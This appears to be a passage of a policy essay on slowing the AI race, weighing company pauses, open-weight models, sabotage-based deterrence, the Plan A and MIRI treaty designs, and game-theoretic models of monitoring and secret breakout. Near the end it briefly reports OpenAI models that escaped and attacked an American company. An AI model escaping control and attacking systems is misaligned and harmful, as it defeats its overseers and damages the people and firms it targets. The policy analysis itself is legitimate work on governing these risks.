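After the July letter, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?", as The Next Web reported. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this worry was overblown because pauses would be short, export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The third reason is much weaker now. The first still has some force, but keeping pauses short also limits what they can achieve.

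American companies lead Chinese developers by about seven months on average, so if they stopped for six months while Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would lose nearly all of that lead. They could pause for a few weeks to fix a specific danger and keep most of it, but a lasting slowdown would need China to take part. American companies outside the deal are a more immediate problem, because they may already be level with the companies that pause.

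Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to deal with. A company can restrict access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people already have. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about seven months, a dangerous ability that a company detects today could be freely available seven months from now, even if every closed developer pauses.

The months before open-weight models catch up are still useful, because companies could spend them preparing everyone else, as Anthropic did with the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. This works better for software flaws than for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software update.

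Openness could also slow the race, in principle. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, companies publish after a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The model also leaves out criminals who would use the same findings, so its result, though interesting, is a poor reason to publish everything.

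### Are the leading companies protecting themselves?

Critics of the July letter suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep smaller ones out. Another critic, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, said, "It is their company. They could just stop." On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

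O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed because he agrees with the text, and that the other signatories he knows are sincere. He suspects that some critics look for hidden motives because it would be frightening if the signatories meant what they said. His testimony is some evidence of their sincerity, particularly since ordinary employees have less to gain from a protected market than their bosses. But sincere employees can still support a rule that benefits their employer.

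Sinofsky has a point, since each company could stop tomorrow without the others. Gan's figures suggest stopping alone would reduce the danger somewhat, though much less than stopping together. OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed training since the letter, at some disadvantage to themselves, which makes it harder to dismiss their warnings as marketing.

Companies could, however, abuse a pausing scheme. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that a company that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. They recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, because faking a dangerous result would probably require several teams to keep quiet.

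In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. A rule that drove out small competitors might therefore make the race safer. But a common limit on three companies lowers the risk to 6%, so lawmakers could get most of the benefit without protecting incumbents. They could apply the limit only above a high compute threshold, where it would bind the companies that asked for it and leave small ones alone until they reached the frontier.

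## Agreements and threats between states

A government that learns its rival is close to AGI can threaten to stop the rival's project or offer to slow down if the rival does too. Either way, it has to know what the rival is doing. The parties to a treaty can agree in advance what each will show the other, but a state that relies on threats has to gather the evidence itself, from a rival with strong reasons to hide it.

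### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, sets out the version that relies on threats. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of one of the AGI definitions compared earlier, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, so a state that expects this has little reason to try. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

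Threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres is attractive because it doesn't require states to sign an agreement or trust each other. Large data centres are also fragile and hard to hide, and a state can sabotage them without being good at AI.

But this kind of deterrence responds to progress, which is harder to detect than the attack that would trigger nuclear retaliation. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't observe each other's progress well enough for the threat to work. The current state of AI measurement supports him. Even METR, which had seen Anthropic's private evidence, disagreed with the company about whether its models had crossed a threshold. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge progress more reliably than METR, and without the company's cooperation.

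### A false alarm and a missed breakout

Suppose an American company builds a two-gigawatt data centre to serve its customers. Chinese analysts can see the building, but they can't tell whether the chips inside are answering questions or training a superintelligence. If they wait for proof, they may be too late to act on it, so China sabotages the site's power supply. The United States knows the site was harmless, so it sees the sabotage as an unprovoked attack. It may retaliate, and it will hide its next project better, which makes the next mistake more likely.

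Made-up numbers can illustrate how common such mistakes could be. Suppose a rival starts a real bid for dominance in 1% of months, and an intelligence service raises the alarm in 90% of those months and, by mistake, in 5% of the others. Over 1,000 months, the service would raise 9 alarms in the 10 months with real bids and about 50 in the other 990. Only about 15% of the alarms would be real. Over five years with no real bid, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%.

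The service could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. If that cut false alarms to 0.5% of quiet months but also made the service miss half of the real bids, about half of its alarms would be real.

A missed breakout, meaning a secret advance by a state that is supposed to be holding back, might begin with a better training method. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. A state that made a similar discovery in secret could use it on chips it already had, in data centres its rivals had judged harmless, with no change visible in satellite images.

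States might also have very little time to react. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes a forecast by the AI Futures Project in which superintelligence arrives two months after top-expert-dominating AI. On that timeline, an intelligence service that needed three months to confirm its suspicions would be too late, even if it became suspicious the day top-expert-dominating AI was achieved.

Hendrycks and his co-authors favour some transparency between rivals, which would reduce both kinds of error. But a state that lets its rival inspect its data centres has already accepted most of what a treaty would require.

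### Two treaty designs

Plan A is the more detailed of two recent designs. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

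Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes an agreement in which the two countries first declare their chips and stop all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes in data centres that each side can audit. Both countries cap capability and raise the cap at the same time and by the same amount. Companies have to publish how they train their models, including logs of activity in their training data centres, but they keep the finished models to themselves and their customers keep their privacy.

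The other design is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It is meant to stop AI development much sooner, before AI could automate AI research. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern it.

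| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the main pause** | AI reaches the level of top human experts | The treaty takes effect |
| **Limit** | A shared ceiling on capability, which rises until the pause | 10²⁴ operations per training run |
| **Research into better methods** | Companies publish it | Banned if it advances general AI or undermines verification |
| **Inspections** | Audited data centres and public research logs | Monitored data centres, interviews with researchers, and checks that permitted training uses approved methods |
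| **Response to a serious violation** | Destroying data centres built since the agreement | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| **End** | 2040, or later if AI still isn't safe | No fixed date, possibly after decades |

Plan A's trigger is the harder one to apply because someone has to decide when a model has reached the level of top human experts, and companies already disagree about when models have reached far lower levels. A country that was behind would want to declare the pause late so that it could catch up first.

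A limit on the number of computing operations is easier for inspectors to check, but better methods soon make it out of date. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a training run within the limit could match today's largest known run in less than six years. They would restrict research into better methods to prevent this. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for inspectors to track through interviews and whistleblowers.

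Restricting what scientists may study is a drastic step, as Scher and colleagues admit. Plan A instead calls for publishing almost everything, so that rival companies and foreign governments can spot dangerous work immediately. One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, warned that researchers might then find and share a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that limiting what researchers can tell each other would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter noted that if a treaty let only the two governments learn of such a method, each could use it without the other knowing.

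I think both sides' answers to this are incomplete. Inspectors can count large clusters of chips but not every computer, so a very efficient method would defeat either treaty.

### Hidden chips and the threat to destroy the rest

Some chips would go untraced under either treaty. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because they are in huge data centres and the manufacturers keep sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

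Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, defends this estimate in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the giant open projects could do it in a few months, so anyone who fears the hidden project should fear today's race even more. That is a good reason to prefer the agreement to the race, but it doesn't show that the agreement would hold, because a government deciding whether to stay in it cares about what its rival might be hiding.

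Kokotajlo worries more about what happens if the agreement collapses. Companies would keep building data centres while it lasted, so a new race would be faster than the old one. He suggests a final step that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033.

Plan A's remedy is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. Chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, where its rival could seize them. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the agreement fails, American and Canadian forces advance on the Chinese sites, and the Chinese staff destroy their chips to stop the Americans from taking them.

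This is deterrence by sabotage, but the targets are agreed in advance and located away from cities, which is an improvement on bombing targets in Virginia. The threat would probably weaken over time. A state that destroyed the other side's chips would expect to lose its own, and Kokotajlo expects that loss to grow as the economy comes to depend on AI. A government might carry out the threat in the first year but hesitate in the fifth, if half of its hospitals and banks by then ran on the chips it would lose.

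Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is still good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. An agreement in 2029 may also come too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so by his estimate there is about an even chance that the agreement would come after the event it is meant to slow down.

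### Why a pause may get harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of two countries to show that growing compute can also undermine a pause that both are still observing. One country is six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI, but the one behind may secretly start again.

The follower progresses through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months rather than six to catch a leader that has stopped. This gives the leader its response window, the time to respond to a breakout before it becomes decisive.

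Both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and compute doubles every six months, so a country that breaks out later has more chips. After 12 months of the pause, the follower would need only 8.61 months to catch up, and after 24 months only 5.74, even though neither country's AI has improved.

Whether the follower cheats depends on what it stands to gain. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring. An open race is worth 1.0, and a breakout that the rival fails to answer in time is worth 3.2. If the rival discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. With a probability p of timely discovery, cheating is worth

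p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2.

This is no more than 2.5 if p is at least 32%. The value of p depends on the length of the window, w, and the intensity of monitoring, m, which is the average number of discoveries per month that monitoring would make while a country was cheating:

p = 1 − e^(−mw).

A shorter window therefore needs more intense monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs under the agreement and in the race.

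| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Do both countries still agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 14.8.

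These dates are not a sound basis for planning a treaty, because Gan assumed the inputs. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and no evidence supports the values that the countries place on survival and control. The results are also very sensitive to the assumed risk of catastrophe. The table uses fairly mild risks, with a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. When Gan uses the 80% that his simulation gives for a race, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to do so is not credible. If the risk in a race is only 28%, cooperation at the original monitoring cost ends almost as soon as it begins.

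The game also assumes that if the follower overtakes a frozen leader, this is decisive. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits the full three years is overtaken and still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first.

The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. As long as chips accumulate, a country can keep the same lead in capability and still have less time to respond. A treaty could allow for this by requiring faster detection each year or by limiting the number of new chips. It could also commit both countries to the same safety research and verify it. In Gan's example, that makes cooperation more valuable, and it lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

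Gan's follower cheats with its whole research programme, but under Plan A it would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so 1.5% of the chips would give about 12% of the speed. That would give the leader a lot more time. But Plan A also aims to let other countries catch up, which would shorten that time. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

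### The price of being inspected

Gan measures the burden of monitoring by the resources it requires, such as inspectors and equipment. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that the greater burden is often the risk to a state's security. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information can help its rival attack it. They think this is the main reason arms control is so rare.

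This problem is severe for AI. An inspector who learns where the chips are, how the site gets its power and who guards it has most of what a saboteur needs. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. Plan A avoids some of the difficulty by publishing the research anyway, but it would still reveal where the targets are.

If the security risk from inspections were as great a burden to a country as the inspections themselves, the total burden would double, and in Gan's example the two countries would never start. Inspection methods that reveal only whether a site passes are therefore worth more to a treaty than their price suggests, because they reduce the security risk, the burden that most often stops states from agreeing.

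### Could self-interest be enough?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they show that a state does better by racing to superintelligence, whatever its rival does, only if states think losing control of AI would do them little enough harm. Critics of a moratorium usually leave out this condition.

In their model, each of two states either pauses or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hits both. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the cost of the catastrophe on the same scale. A state whose rival is pausing does best to pause too if

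C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance (0.85) that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and q is the chance that the rival wins if both states do the same thing. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced.

Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The formulas give three outcomes:

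- **C below about 1.6:** Both race.
- **C between about 1.6 and 8.9:** Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **C above about 8.9:** Both pause, whatever they expect.

The middle case is another stag hunt, where monitoring helps most. If σ rises to 0.2, the two cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is unsure what superintelligence requires gains less from a sprint.

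This can fail when one state has a large lead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, and σ is again 0.1, it pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4. The state behind, which would otherwise probably lose, keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while its rival races, and better monitoring would let the leader see this but not prevent it.

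Human extinction would seem to be far more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. But states act on what their leaders believe, and the paper is less convincing about those beliefs. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that the perceived harm is rising, but one of their examples, the 2023 US executive order on AI safety, is no longer in force. The 15% risk is also an assumption, based loosely on surveys of researchers. A leader who thought racing carried only a 2% risk would join a pause only if C were at least about 3.5, rather than 1.6.

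Other countries would have to pause too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the treaty elsewhere, the next country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years.

### The case for going faster

The political scientist Sarah Kreps has argued that faster development could be more stable, whereas everything so far has assumed that slower is safer. One possible reason is that a long approach to AGI gives states more time to frighten each other. If the chance of an attack on a rival's data centres were 1% a month while the contest was undecided, the total chance would be 17% over 18 months and 45% over five years.

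Treaties may also not last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project gives this as a main reason not to pause for several decades, because the pause would probably collapse and the race would resume under worse conditions. Even people who want a slowdown therefore accept part of the argument for speed.

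But the monthly risk of an attack would probably change with the pace of progress. Faster progress gives each government less time to check an alarm and more reason to fear being a month late. If the risk rose above about 3.3% a month, 18 months of fast progress would be more dangerous than five years of slow progress. Faster progress also doesn't reduce the danger from the AI itself, which in Gan's models depends mostly on how long safety researchers have had to work.

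### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither is a form of monitoring, and neither limits what the two countries can build.

The channel could still be useful in a false alarm. The OpenAI models that escaped in July attacked an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether it was under attack. A message from Washington calling the break-in an accident would help, but a government that had launched a real attack would say the same thing, so someone would also have to be able to check the claim.

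Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. An incident channel is a reasonable start. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests requiring frontier companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half for research today. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25–50%, and thinks it would also slow China because Chinese developers rely so heavily on American ideas.

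He admits he hasn't worked the rule out in detail. But it wouldn't need China's consent. Checking it would also give American inspectors practice at telling research from work for customers inside a data centre, which they would have to do under Plan A.
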